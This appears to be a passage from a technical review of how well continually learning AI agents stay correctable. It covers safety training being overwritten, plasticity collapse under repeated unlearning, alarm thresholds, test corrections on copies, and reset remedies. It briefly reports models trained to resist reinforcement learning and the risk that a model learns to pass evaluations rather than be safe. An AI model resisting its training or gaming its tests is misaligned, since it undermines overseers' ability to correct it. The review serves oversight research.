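Here $|\mathcal D_i|$ is the size of one training dataset and $\Delta D_i$ is how far further training moves the model away from that dataset. Their product is the same for every dataset, so the model moves furthest from the smallest one. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and safety training used 20 million, further training would move the model 100,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions about the data and how well a model compresses them, so the exact ratio is not a realistic forecast.

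Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples from the first set started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The early drop was also steeper for larger models among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and for versions with more pretraining among TinyLlama models trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

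In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a model was trained towards its earlier behaviour, though in one case the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The two directions used different target answers, so some of the gap may arise because one set was easier to predict.

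Rapid drift is a sign that a correction did not last. It is hardly a sign of lost plasticity, because a model that changes its behaviour after a few hundred examples is learning quickly. If longer pretraining had mainly reduced plasticity, the later TinyLlama checkpoints should have changed more slowly than the earlier ones.

Elasticity could also make some corrections easier. When a bad habit comes from a few thousand recent examples, the pull towards pretraining works against the habit, which may help explain why emergent misalignment has been corrected quickly. But if an agent has practised the habit through months of daily work, the correction comes from the smaller dataset and, by the same reasoning, would be lost first.

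More safety training doesn't always lead to faster drift. *LoX* (2025) found that safety became more robust as the amount of safety training increased. One difference is that its later training included ordinary mathematics problems, while Ji and colleagues trained directly on the opposite behaviour. *LoX* also found that the effect of safety training can be concentrated in a few directions of the weight changes. In most of its models, keeping only three of these directions was enough to block every attack in the test. *LoX* calls the number of directions needed the effective rank, which is unrelated to the effective rank of a layer's features.

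*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* applies elasticity to individual training examples and attributes most of the drift to those with large gradients. Large gradients on the agent's daily work might therefore warn a developer that a correction is about to wear off, though large gradients on the corrective examples can be a good sign.

### Faster the second time

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how one training step changes the probability of a good answer. In a simplified version with a single token, where no token can be both good and bad, the change is proportional to

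$$a(1-a)\Big[(1-a)\sum_j q_j^2-a\sum_i p_i^2+D\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the current probability of a good answer, $p_i$ is the probability of each good token among good answers, and $q_j$ is the probability of each bad token among bad answers. $D$ is the push from the training example, and Huang and colleagues call the two terms before it the rebound force.

Suppose there is one good token and one bad one, so that both sums are 1, and that $D$ is 1 for a good example and −1 for a bad one. If the model gives the good answer 90% of the time, the bracket is 0.2 for a good example and −1.8 for a bad one, so a bad example has nine times the effect. If the model gives the good answer 10% of the time, a good example has nine times the effect of a bad one. This is partly because a model has little to learn from answers it already gives.

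According to this formula, strong good behaviour and strong bad behaviour are therefore both easy to reverse. The rebound is weaker when answers are varied. For example, spreading the good answers evenly over ten tokens instead of one lowers $\sum_i p_i^2$ from 1 to 0.1. The factor $a(1-a)$ makes every change slow when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer.

Huang and colleagues also predicted that after other training had weakened a model's good behaviour, the model would relearn it faster than it had first learned it. They confirmed this in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite over repeated rounds.

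Both results can be right. Earlier lessons may help at first, while damage from repeated training builds up and eventually outweighs the benefit, much as language models first improved at learning Vietnamese and later got worse. The theory can't show when this would happen, because it assumes that the tangent kernel stays relatively stable during a short period of fine-tuning. Loss of plasticity would involve the long-term change in the kernel that this assumption excludes.

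### Sixty requests to forget

The closest experiment to a long series of corrections was done on image classifiers. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which is training a model to forget particular examples, for instance when someone asks for their data to be deleted. They gave the same network dozens of unlearning requests in sequence. Each request covered a random 1% of the training images in one version of the experiment, and all the images of one class in the other.

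They tested five unlearning methods. One simply retrains the network on the remaining data, while others also raise the loss on the data to be forgotten or train the network to give those images random labels. Shi and colleagues describe them all with a single objective,

$$J_t=\lambda L_{R_t}-L_{F_t}$$

where $L_{F_t}$ is the loss on the data to be forgotten at request $t$, $L_{R_t}$ is the loss on the data to be kept, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to keeping it. Training lowers $J_t$, so it pushes the first loss up and the second down.

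After each request, they measured the network's accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget. With random images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, this accuracy rose over the sequence for all five methods. By the last request, it was about 33.2% higher on average than when the same methods handled a single request on the original network. The comparison shows that the methods could forget such images before the network had been through the earlier requests.

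The results were more varied when each request covered a whole class. Three methods again got worse at forgetting. The other two showed no clear decline, but classes they had successfully removed later came back, even though the network had not seen those images again. With one of these methods, the network relearned most of the classes it had forgotten between about the 35th and 60th requests.

Shi and colleagues call both problems plasticity collapse. For correctability, worsening forgetting means the network is failing to respond to training, and the return of old classes means earlier corrections have not lasted. The collapse was not universal. On CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, some methods damaged the network's general accuracy and others barely worked even for one request, so those cases could not test for plasticity collapse.

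### Why repeated forgetting might fail

Shi and colleagues explain the collapse with a linear model. Successive requests often change the weights in some of the same directions. If the push to forget outweighs the push to keep by at least $\rho$ in a shared direction, then $n$ requests multiply any existing component of the weights in that direction by at least

$$(1+\rho)^n$$

With $\rho=0.05$, sixty requests give a factor of about 19. For the weights to stay within bounds, something has to offset this growth. Training can make smaller changes in the shared direction, which leaves new data only partly forgotten, or it can reverse earlier changes, which may bring old data back. The proof doesn't show that training will do either.

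To look for these effects, the researchers recorded the change in weights $u_t$ at each request and calculated how much of it lay in the shared direction $W$:

$$\mathrm{ER}_t=\frac{\|P_Wu_t\|^2}{\|u_t\|^2}$$

$P_Wu_t$ is the part of the change $u_t$ that lies along $W$. If a change measures 3 along $W$ and 4 at right angles to it, the energy ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. Where forgetting got worse, both the energy ratio and the overall size of the changes fell. Where old classes returned, the changes along $W$ were close to zero or kept switching sign.

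The energy ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could fall even if the requests had no important direction in common. Shi and colleagues estimated $W$ from the whole series of changes, as the single direction that best accounts for them. Large changes count for more in this estimate, and the early changes were the largest, so the estimated direction will tend to match the early changes better than the later ones.

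Shi and colleagues suggest using the energy ratio to monitor a network during unlearning. A developer would then have to estimate $W$ from past requests alone, which Shi and colleagues did not test. The size of each change is easier to use because it requires no later data. A developer could check whether unusually small changes during one correction predict a poor response to the next, but Shi and colleagues only compared each change with the result of the same request.

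Unlearning also differs from most corrections because its methods mainly try to stop a network from giving an old answer, while a developer usually wants a particular new one. Shi and colleagues trained the network only on requests to forget. An agent would also learn from its daily work between corrections, which might repair some of this damage or add to it.

### Metrics and corrections have not been tested together

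No published study appears to have measured dormancy, feature rank, weight norm or curvature in a misbehaving model and then tested whether those measurements predicted how the model responded to correction.

| Study | Main limit on correction or on its lasting effect | Internal measurements reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Some misbehaviour remained on broader tests | Activity of features linked to malicious characters |
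| Dubiński and colleagues | Misbehaviour remained in settings like the bad training | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Later bad training overwrote the correction | Gradient norm and adapter direction, during training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Later corrections worked less well, for unclear reasons | None |
| Ji and colleagues | Later training overwrote good behaviour | None beyond training loss |
| Huang and colleagues | Later training overwrote good behaviour, but relearning was faster | None of the four metrics |
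| Shi and colleagues | New forgetting got worse, or forgotten data returned | Size and direction of each weight change |

None of these studies found a model acting to make its training less effective, but they were unlikely to find one. Most used fixed examples chosen by the researchers, whereas the models that Jang and colleagues trained to resist reinforcement learning could influence their training data.

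Practical obstacles explain some of the missing measurements. Researchers outside OpenAI can fine-tune GPT-4o but cannot inspect its weights or activations. When a model is trained with adapters, its original weights stay frozen, so their norm can't change however much the model's behaviour does.

The models also had little time to lose plasticity between the start of the bad training and the correction. Six thousand examples of insecure code are far less training than the tens of billions of tokens that preceded the decline in even the smallest models tested on Vietnamese. Quick correction after such short training is therefore weak evidence that an agent would still respond well to correction after months of continual learning.

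Some studies measured a model's internal state before further training, but that training wasn't corrective. Han and colleagues gave their pretrained models only a first round of safety training, and *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tested its models only on a new language.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also comes close to testing corrective training. It measured the effective rank of the readout's weight matrix in a set of OLMo models, then fine-tuned them on Python code. Some models ended with a much worse loss than others of equal or lower rank, and rank didn't predict how much the models forgot either. The rank of a layer's features might do better than the rank of a weight matrix, but a developer would need evidence of that before relying on feature rank to predict how an agent will respond to correction.

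## Using the metrics as a warning: thresholds, false alarms and test training on a copy

A metric that tends to worsen as an agent becomes harder to correct can serve as an alarm only if the developer decides in advance which reading calls for action and gets that reading early enough to act. The alarm should also miss few checkpoints that have lost correctability and raise few false alarms.

### Why most flags could be wrong

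Take an invented example in which 5 of an agent's 100 checkpoints have lost correctability. An alarm catches 80% of these 5 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 95. It raises 23 flags, of which only 4 are right, because there are so many more healthy checkpoints to flag by mistake. In general, suppose a share $p$ of checkpoints have lost correctability, and the alarm flags a share $c$ of these and a share $f$ of the rest. The share of flags that are right is

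$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}$$

In the example, only 17% of flagged checkpoints have lost correctability. Catching all 5 bad checkpoints would raise this share only to 21%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 46%. The absence of a flag is more reliable, since only 1 of the 77 unflagged checkpoints has lost correctability.

A team that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, produces about 34 checkpoints a week. With this alarm, it would get six or seven false flags a week. If the errors were independent, waiting for two flags in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to 4%, though the alarm would then catch only 64% of the bad checkpoints. But successive checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so a metric that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next.

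Ranking scores like those of Wang and colleagues don't provide a threshold either. A metric could rank every checkpoint correctly, and the developer still wouldn't know at what value correctability is lost. To find out, the developer needs examples of checkpoints that have lost correctability, which may be scarce. If an alarm caught 4 out of 5 such checkpoints in a trial, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from 28% to over 99%. Choosing the threshold to fit those same 5 checkpoints would also inflate the measured catch rate.

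### A working alarm on behaviour

Guo and colleagues built an alarm with a preset threshold into SafeAnchor, their method for preserving a model's safety training while it learns medicine, law and programming in turn. After each subject, SafeAnchor gives the model 200 harmful requests, and a second model judges whether it refused. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below its original level, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and data from the current subject, then tests it again. A model that originally refused 180 of the requests would set off the alarm by refusing fewer than 171.

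The alarm went off 3 times in 15 rounds of training, mostly after rounds on programming. It might have gone off more often if SafeAnchor did not also steer updates away from the directions in weight space that matter most for safety. A repair of 100 steps raised the safety score by 1.9 points, and one of 200 steps raised it by 2.7. Extending the repair to 400 steps added only 0.2 points and lowered the score on the subject the model was learning by 0.4 points.

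This alarm detects lost safety behaviour rather than lost correctability, but the points recovered per repair come close to measuring correctability. A developer who recorded them after every repair could see whether repairs were becoming less effective. However, the developer would get new data only after the agent had already started to misbehave.

### Test training on a copy

A developer can measure correctability before anything goes wrong by correcting a copy of the agent:

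1. Copy the current checkpoint and restart the optimiser.
2. Train the copy on a fixed set of corrective examples, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps each time.
3. Every few steps, record the loss and test the copy's behaviour on prompts that are not in the training set.
4. Compare the results with those of the same training on an earlier checkpoint that responded well.
5. Discard the copy.

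The Vietnamese learning test worked in the same way, but with a new language instead of a correction. The developer could measure the fall in loss by the k-step gain, and the change in behaviour by the number of steps needed to reach a target. If the earlier checkpoint needed 40 steps to refuse 95% of the test requests and the current one needs 80, correction has become half as fast. Repeating the training with the examples in a different order would help show whether the difference is due to chance.

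Discarding the copy also prevents the agent from training on the test, provided that no record of the test enters its daily training data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a continually learning model may learn to pass tests rather than to be safe if evaluators test it all the time.

The amount of extra computing depends on the test. Each Vietnamese test added an eighth to the training in its cycle. A short correction takes much less. Guo and colleagues' 200-step repair took about 5 minutes on two graphics processors, but their model had 7 billion weights and they trained only small adapters. A developer who plans to correct an agent by changing all its weights should test it that way, because an adapter might learn easily when the network itself no longer does.

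Choosing the test correction is harder, because a well-behaved agent has no bad habit to remove. The developer could teach the copy an arbitrary harmless rule, such as declining to discuss a fictional product. This tests whether the agent can learn a new refusal, but not whether it can give up an old habit. Training a bad habit into the copy and then removing it is closer to a real correction. However, a copy that has lost plasticity may also be slow to pick up the bad habit, which could make the correction look easy because there is less to correct. The developer should therefore record both steps, and use several different corrections, since trainability varies with the task.

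A corrected copy may pass a good test and still misbehave in situations nobody tested, as some language models did after corrections that seemed to work. The test also doesn't measure how long a correction lasts unless the developer puts the copy back on ordinary work for a while before discarding it. Each test measures only the agent's present state, so advance warning has to come from a trend over several tests.

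### Predicting the result from the first hundred steps

Test training on a copy could be shorter if the beginning of a run predicted its final result. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. The runs used different datasets and training settings, and the researchers tried to predict each model's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

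Their predictor, a set of decision trees, combines 14 static features with 10 from a 100-step trial run. The static features mostly describe the dataset, including its size and share of near-duplicates. The trial-run features include how fast and steadily the loss falls, how large and consistent the gradients are, and how flat the loss is around the current weights.

On 370 runs held back for testing, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score. The error was 3.50 points with the static features alone and 3.38 with the trial run alone, so adding early training signals to the static features improved the predictions. Extending the trial run's loss curve in a straight line gave an error of 7.43 points. Doubling the trial to 200 steps hardly improved the predictions and raised the average time from about 8 to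 12 minutes.

The predictor does not transfer unchanged to other models. Luo and colleagues trained new versions for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B on much smaller collections of runs, with errors of 5.02 and 3.75 points respectively. They tested only adapter training and warn that the tool is not a safety filter.

They then used the predictions to decide which runs to continue, and counted a run as a success if its final score was above a chosen threshold. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other figures.

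| Score needed for success | Runs that succeeded | Runs selected | Successes among those selected, as a share of all successes | Selected runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 96.0% | about 97% |
| 55% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 94.5% | about 100% |
| 60% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 91.3% | about 100% |
| 65% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 88.0% | about 95% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 84.0% | about 28% |

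The same predictor was right about nearly every run it selected at the lower thresholds, but wrong about most of the runs it selected at 70%. Few runs scored above 70%, and many scored between 65% and 70%, where a small error can put a run on the wrong side of the threshold. The rare event here is a success rather than a failure, but an alarm for lost correctability would have the same problem.

Luo and colleagues also kept the starting model fixed and varied the data and settings, whereas a developer testing a copy needs to compare checkpoints using the same data and settings. The dataset's static features would be the same for every checkpoint, so they could not help distinguish between them. Dormancy, feature rank and weight norm could replace those features, but the results don't show whether a short trial run would add information beyond what these metrics provide.

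A short trial can also mislead. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the expected squared error of the best possible prediction after $c$ trial steps into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(c)=\mathcal L_{\text{int}}+V(c),\qquad V(c)\approx Kc^{-\alpha}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ is the error that would remain however long the trial, and $V(c)$ is the part that a longer trial can remove. $K$ sets the size of the removable part and $\alpha$ how quickly it shrinks. If $\alpha$ is 1, a trial ten times as long leaves a tenth of the removable error. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the same improvement takes a trial 10,000 times as long. The best length is the point where one more step reduces the error by exactly as much as the step is worth in compute. With a price of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, this is

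$$c^*=\left(\frac{\alpha K}{\gamma\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+1}}$$

For $\alpha=1$, $K=100$ and a price of 0.01, the best length is 100 steps.

Luo, Wang and Tang justify the power-law approximation only for the later, more regular part of training. They checked its general shape by repeating the fine-tuning 1,500 times for each task and trial length. A few steps were enough for judging whether film reviews were positive. On school mathematics problems, progress often stalled for long stretches, so short trials gave unstable predictions. Longer trials hardly helped on tasks with noisy labels.

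Nobody seems to have measured where corrective training falls between these cases. A copy whose refusals hardly improve in 100 steps might have lost plasticity, or it might be about to learn to refuse. A developer should therefore run the first few copy tests for as many steps as a real correction takes before relying on shorter tests.

### Speed of adjustment as a safety limit

An agent that can still learn may learn too slowly to stay safe. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes restricting an agent whenever its environment is about to change faster than it can safely adapt. A network summarises recent experience as a point $\hat\kappa_t$, and a second network forecasts where that point will be a short time $\Delta$ later. The program compares the distance between the two points with the agent's capacity to recover:

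$$A_t=\|\hat\kappa_{t+\Delta}-\hat\kappa_t\|,\qquad \rho_t\approx\frac{A_t}{C_{\text{adapt}}}$$

The developer estimates $C_{\text{adapt}}$ as a chosen quantile of the sizes of earlier changes after which the agent returned to an acceptable rate of safety violations in time. If this capacity is 2 and the forecast change is 3, the ratio of change to capacity is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 lowers the level of risk the agent may take. A shield then replaces actions that exceed this level with safer ones, and a penalty in the reward discourages risky actions during training.

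Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density and behaviour kept changing. Over 10 runs, the average share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a change fell from 6.9% to 4.4%. The shield without the reward penalty did better later, with 3.1% unsafe steps against 4.0% for the full method. But the traffic changed every two steps on average, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 more changes, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the agent recovers from a single change. The results also leave out how well the car drove, so some of the improvement may come from excessive caution.

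Tomashevskiy points out that $C_{\text{adapt}}$ is not a measure of plasticity. It is based on past behaviour, so it would be too high for an agent that has since lost plasticity, and the restrictions would come too late. It also ignores failures. If an agent recovered from only one in ten large changes, that one success would still count towards its capacity.

The same idea applies to corrections if the developer sets a deadline. Suppose a newly discovered fault must be corrected within a day, and test training on a copy shows that a correction of that kind now takes two. The agent can still learn, but the developer should either restrict what it may do until the correction is finished or prevent corrections from becoming that slow.

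### Limits on drift and renewed testing

Other proposals limit how far a deployed agent may change before someone tests it again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatic re-evaluation when a model moves too far from the version that evaluators approved, and detailed logs of what the model has learned. It also proposes continuous certification, which would let regulators see a model's behaviour in real time, and checking after each batch of updates that the internal features responsible for refusals are still there. The Initiative says that none of its policy proposals is fully developed and that the tools for tracking such features don't yet exist. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* sets a tolerance for the loss of safety during training.

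*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which two successive versions of a system choose different outcomes:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_x\big[g_t(x)\ne g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is version $t$'s choice for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If the choice changes for 6 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 0.6%. A change may be an improvement, so *RADE* uses the measure to find requests that need inspection. It recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from past data. The measure does not detect when an answer becomes harmful, because the choice is still to answer.

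Small changes can also add up. If each of 50 updates changes an agent's choices on 0.6% of requests, every update stays within a 1% limit, but the agent could end up choosing differently on as many as 30% of requests. Comparing each version with the one that evaluators approved, as the Initiative proposes, would reveal the total change.

A limit on drift could mislead developers about correctability. An agent that is losing plasticity changes less and less, so its drift may fall, which looks like an improvement, even as it becomes harder to correct. Developers need a separate test of how it responds to training.

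### What operators publish

No operator of a system with frequent weight updates appears to publish dormancy, feature rank, curvature or any other measure of plasticity. Some may track them privately.

For version 1.5 of Cursor's coding model, Composer, Jackson and colleagues report that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They also track how often Composer edits code, and so noticed that it was avoiding risky edits. These metrics measure how well the agent works, but they could also help to measure correctability. After each change to the reward, Cursor could record how many updates the editing rate takes to recover, and check whether this number grows over the months.

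*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) discusses two other deployed learners. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Since 2021, Lyft has matched drivers with passengers using a system that learns from its own results. Before releasing it globally, Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between two methods over successive periods. Lyft's researchers acknowledged that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself. The published results cited in *Position* cover acceptance rates, completed rides and revenue, so they don't show how either system responds to correction.

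### A proposal for combining metrics and copy tests

Low-compute metrics and test training on a copy of the agent could make up for each other's weaknesses. The following scheme is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested.

At every checkpoint, the developer would compute a few metrics that take little compute, including each layer's share of dormant units on the inputs of the test corrections. Optimization readiness on the same corrections would also be useful, since it uses the right answers and ranked checkpoints best in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The developer could set the first thresholds from the agent's early history, when corrections still worked well. If a metric crossed its threshold, the developer would run test training on a copy rather than change the agent immediately.

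In the invented example, this would mean 23 copy tests instead of 100. Suppose each copy test gives the right answer 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the metrics' errors. On average, the tests would then confirm about 3.8 of the 4 correct flags and 0.95 of the 19 false ones. About 80% of the confirmed flags would be right, compared with 17% of the flags before testing.

The developer would also run a copy test on every tenth checkpoint, whatever the metrics showed, bringing the total to about 31 tests. If an agent lost correctability without setting off the alarm and did not recover, a scheduled test would probably detect the loss within ten checkpoints, or about two days at one checkpoint every five hours. When a copy test confirmed a problem, the developer would pause the agent's daily learning and keep the last checkpoint that had passed.

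The scheduled tests would also show how often the metrics miss a problem, which testing only flagged checkpoints cannot show. The developer could use the results to adjust the thresholds, then judge the new thresholds only on later checkpoints. If flagged checkpoints responded to correction no worse than unflagged ones, the developer should drop the metrics and use the compute for more frequent copy tests.

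## How resets and other remedies restore the ability to learn

If test training on a copy shows that an agent has become hard to correct, the developer has to restore its ability to learn before correcting it. A network with fresh random weights learns well, but resetting every weight would erase what the agent has learned. Most remedies therefore move some of the weights partway back to fresh random values and try to preserve the rest of the agent's knowledge.

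### Full resets

The crudest remedy is to reset whole layers. In the version that Nikishin and others introduced for reinforcement learning in 2022, the program trains the agent for a fixed number of updates, gives some or all of its layers new random weights, and continues training. The agent's past experience stays in the replay buffer, so the agent can learn from it again. The reset removes dead units, large weights and low-rank features all at once.

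A reset also changes how much the agent's earliest experience counts. Suppose an agent stores one experience per step and trains on one randomly chosen stored experience per step. After a million steps, it will have trained on the experience from step 1,000 about seven times on average, and on the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times. A fresh network that starts at step one million will train on both equally often, on average.

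Bordne and Biedenkapp tested full resets on their three simulated bodies, with noise in the observations or the actions. Every 200,000 steps, they reset the actor, the critics and the optimiser's state. They compared agents with resets to ordinary agents, agents with layer normalisation, and agents with both remedies. Agents with resets had higher combined scores than ordinary agents at every noise level, and under observation noise the difference grew as the noise increased. None of the remedies helped on the easiest task, the two-legged walker.

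Combining resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Consistent with this, the measured drop in plasticity after each reset shrank until it almost disappeared with resets alone, but some drop remained after every reset when layer normalisation was added. Layer normalisation seems mainly to have stopped the critics' estimates from growing out of control. Under action noise, however, the combination did better than resets alone, and each setting had only five runs, so the result is no reason to avoid layer normalisation in general. It does show that combining two helpful remedies may not help more than using one.

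### Twin networks

An agent performs badly just after a full reset, because it has to act before it has relearned its task. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, avoid this by training two networks that take turns. The active network acts, and the passive one learns from the same experience. At a fixed interval, the program resets the active network and makes it passive, while the trained passive network takes over. The number of steps between swaps is

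$$\frac{U}{R\times N}$$

where $U$ is the number of updates a network receives between its resets, $R$ is the number of updates per step and $N$ is the number of networks. With 200,000 updates, one update per step and two networks, the networks swap every 100,000 steps. Each network therefore trains for 100,000 steps before it acts.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested AltNet on four simulated control tasks, with one or four updates per step, and compared average returns (total rewards) over a million steps of training. AltNet clearly beat the ordinary agent in six of the eight settings and plain resets in five, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals. It clearly beat an earlier method, which resets a group of networks one at a time, in only two. Halving the networks' combined size barely changed AltNet's performance, so its advantage doesn't come from having more weights.

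Both the resets and the stored experience mattered. On a task where learning had levelled off after about 500,000 steps, performance declined if the program stopped resetting after 400,000 steps or if the replay buffer held only the latest 400,000 experiences. AltNet still worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. The passive network learned from the active network's new experience instead, and AltNet nearly doubled the return of a simulated ant.

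Maheshwari and colleagues used main tasks that did not change during training and treated performance as a stand-in for plasticity. Their results therefore show that alternating resets can produce agents that perform better, but they are only indirect evidence that those agents would respond better to a correction.

### Recycling dormant units

A full reset discards working units along with broken ones. ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes only the dormant units:

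1. At regular intervals, score every unit by its average activity relative to its layer.
2. Give each unit at or below the threshold fresh random incoming weights.
3. Set that unit's outgoing weights to zero.
4. Continue training.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero keeps the network's output almost unchanged at the moment of the reset. Unit $i$ adds $v_{ki}h_i(x)$ to the input of unit $k$ in the next layer, where $h_i(x)$ is its output and $v_{ki}$ its outgoing weight. If unit $i$ was silent on every input, this product was already zero, and setting $v_{ki}=0$ keeps it zero whatever the new incoming weights are. If the unit had a small output of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 2, the reset removes only 0.1 from the input of unit $k$. Random outgoing weights would add an arbitrary signal to the next layer, and Sokar and colleagues found that using them gave similar or worse returns.

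The recycled unit can still learn. Its output is no longer zero, so the first update moves its outgoing weights. Once those weights are nonzero, an error signal can pass back through them and the incoming weights begin to learn too.

On 17 Atari games, with one update per step, ReDo scored higher than periodic resets of the last hidden layer and higher than weight decay. It also prevented the collapse in performance that ordinary agents suffered when they trained more often on each experience. The choice of units mattered, because performance collapsed when Sokar and colleagues recycled the same number of random units or the most active ones.

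ReDo does not always reduce dormancy, though, as Robine and colleagues' results on incremental CIFAR showed.

### Replacing a few units at a time

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues proposed, spreads the resets out over the whole of training. Instead of recycling many units at intervals, it replaces a small fraction of the least useful ones after each example. One common version of its usefulness score is a running average,

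$$u_i\leftarrow\beta u_i+(1-\beta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|v_{ki}|$$

where $\beta$ is a number just below 1, such as 0.99. A unit scores highly if it is active and the next layer gives its output large weights. The dormancy score would miss a unit that is very active but has outgoing weights near zero, while this score would be close to zero.

A new unit has outgoing weights of zero, so its usefulness also starts at zero, and continual backpropagation would soon replace it without protection. The algorithm therefore protects each new unit from replacement for a set number of updates. The replacement rate sets the fraction of unprotected units replaced per update. With 1,000 unprotected units and a rate of 0.0001, the algorithm replaces one unit every ten updates.

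Dohare and colleagues reported that this method appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely in their supervised tests. They also found that some common training methods, including Adam and dropout, worsened the loss of plasticity.

### Pulling weights back gently

Shrink and perturb changes every weight a little. Ash and Adams introduced it in 2020, after finding that a network trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it ended up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. At intervals, the program applies

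$$\theta\leftarrow(1-s)\,\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$$

where $s$ is a small fraction, $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by 10% multiplies every output by about 0.73. The network still ranks its answers in the same order but is less confident in them. Shrinking can't revive a dead unit in such a network, because the unit's sum stays negative, so that depends on the noise.

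An ordinary penalty on large weights slows their growth but, as Maheshwari and colleagues note, can make the loss of feature rank worse. L2 Init instead penalises the distance from the network's starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

Suppose a dead unit has an incoming weight of 3 that started at 0.5. The unit gets no gradient from the data, so an ordinary L2 penalty would shrink the weight to 0, while L2 Init would return it to 0.5. If the unit's other weights also return to their starting values, it may become active again. For a pretrained agent, a developer would probably use the weights at release as $\theta_0$, since pulling the weights towards their original random values would also erase what the agent learned in pretraining. The effect would resemble blending the agent with a base model.

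A developer can also change the data rather than the weights. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports that networks kept their plasticity when tasks changed gradually. It also reports that abrupt changes did less damage when the researchers blended old and new inputs and outputs, or phased in the new task by sampling from both tasks. Developers could phase in corrective examples too, but this would delay the correction.

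### Adjusting each unit according to its usefulness

ReDo and continual backpropagation choose their targets but change them abruptly, while shrink and perturb is gentle but treats every unit alike. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, combine the two approaches. Their method (CPR) scores each unit by the size of the gradient on its incoming weights, relative to the layer's average and smoothed over recent updates. It then moves the unit a fraction $r_i$ of the way towards a fresh start:

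$$r_i=\rho\,\min\!\Big(\frac{2}{1+e^{\kappa(u_i-1)}},\,1\Big)$$

$$w_i\leftarrow(1-r_i)\,w_i+r_i\,\xi_i,\qquad v_i\leftarrow(1-r_i)\,v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the unit's score, $w_i$ and $v_i$ are its incoming and outgoing weights, and $\xi_i$ is a set of fresh random weights. $\rho$ is the largest fraction of the way that a unit's weights can move toward the fresh ones, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the method distinguishes useful units from the rest. With McCutcheon and colleagues' usual settings of $\rho = 0.015$ and $\kappa = 16$, the weights of a unit scoring at or below the average move 1.5% of the way. Those of a unit 10% above the average move about 0.5%, and those of a unit 50% above it hardly move. The program repeats this every 1,000 updates.

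Other remedies are extreme cases of the same rule. If $r_i$ is 1 for the selected units and 0 for the rest, the result is a full unit reset like ReDo's. If $\kappa$ is 0, every unit moves by the same fraction, much as in shrink and perturb.

McCutcheon and colleagues trained a simulated ant and humanoid for 400 million steps while the ground's friction changed every 20 million steps. They ran each method 15 times and averaged the middle half of the results. ReGraMa, from *Measure gradients, not activations!*, resets units with small gradients.

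| Method | Ant, highest return | Ant, final return | Humanoid, final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 | 4,611 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 | 2,487 |
| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 | 4,001 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 | 2,021 |
| Shrink and perturb | 7,812 | −341 | 3,477 |
| Adam, no remedy | 8,034 | −1,921 | 1,737 |

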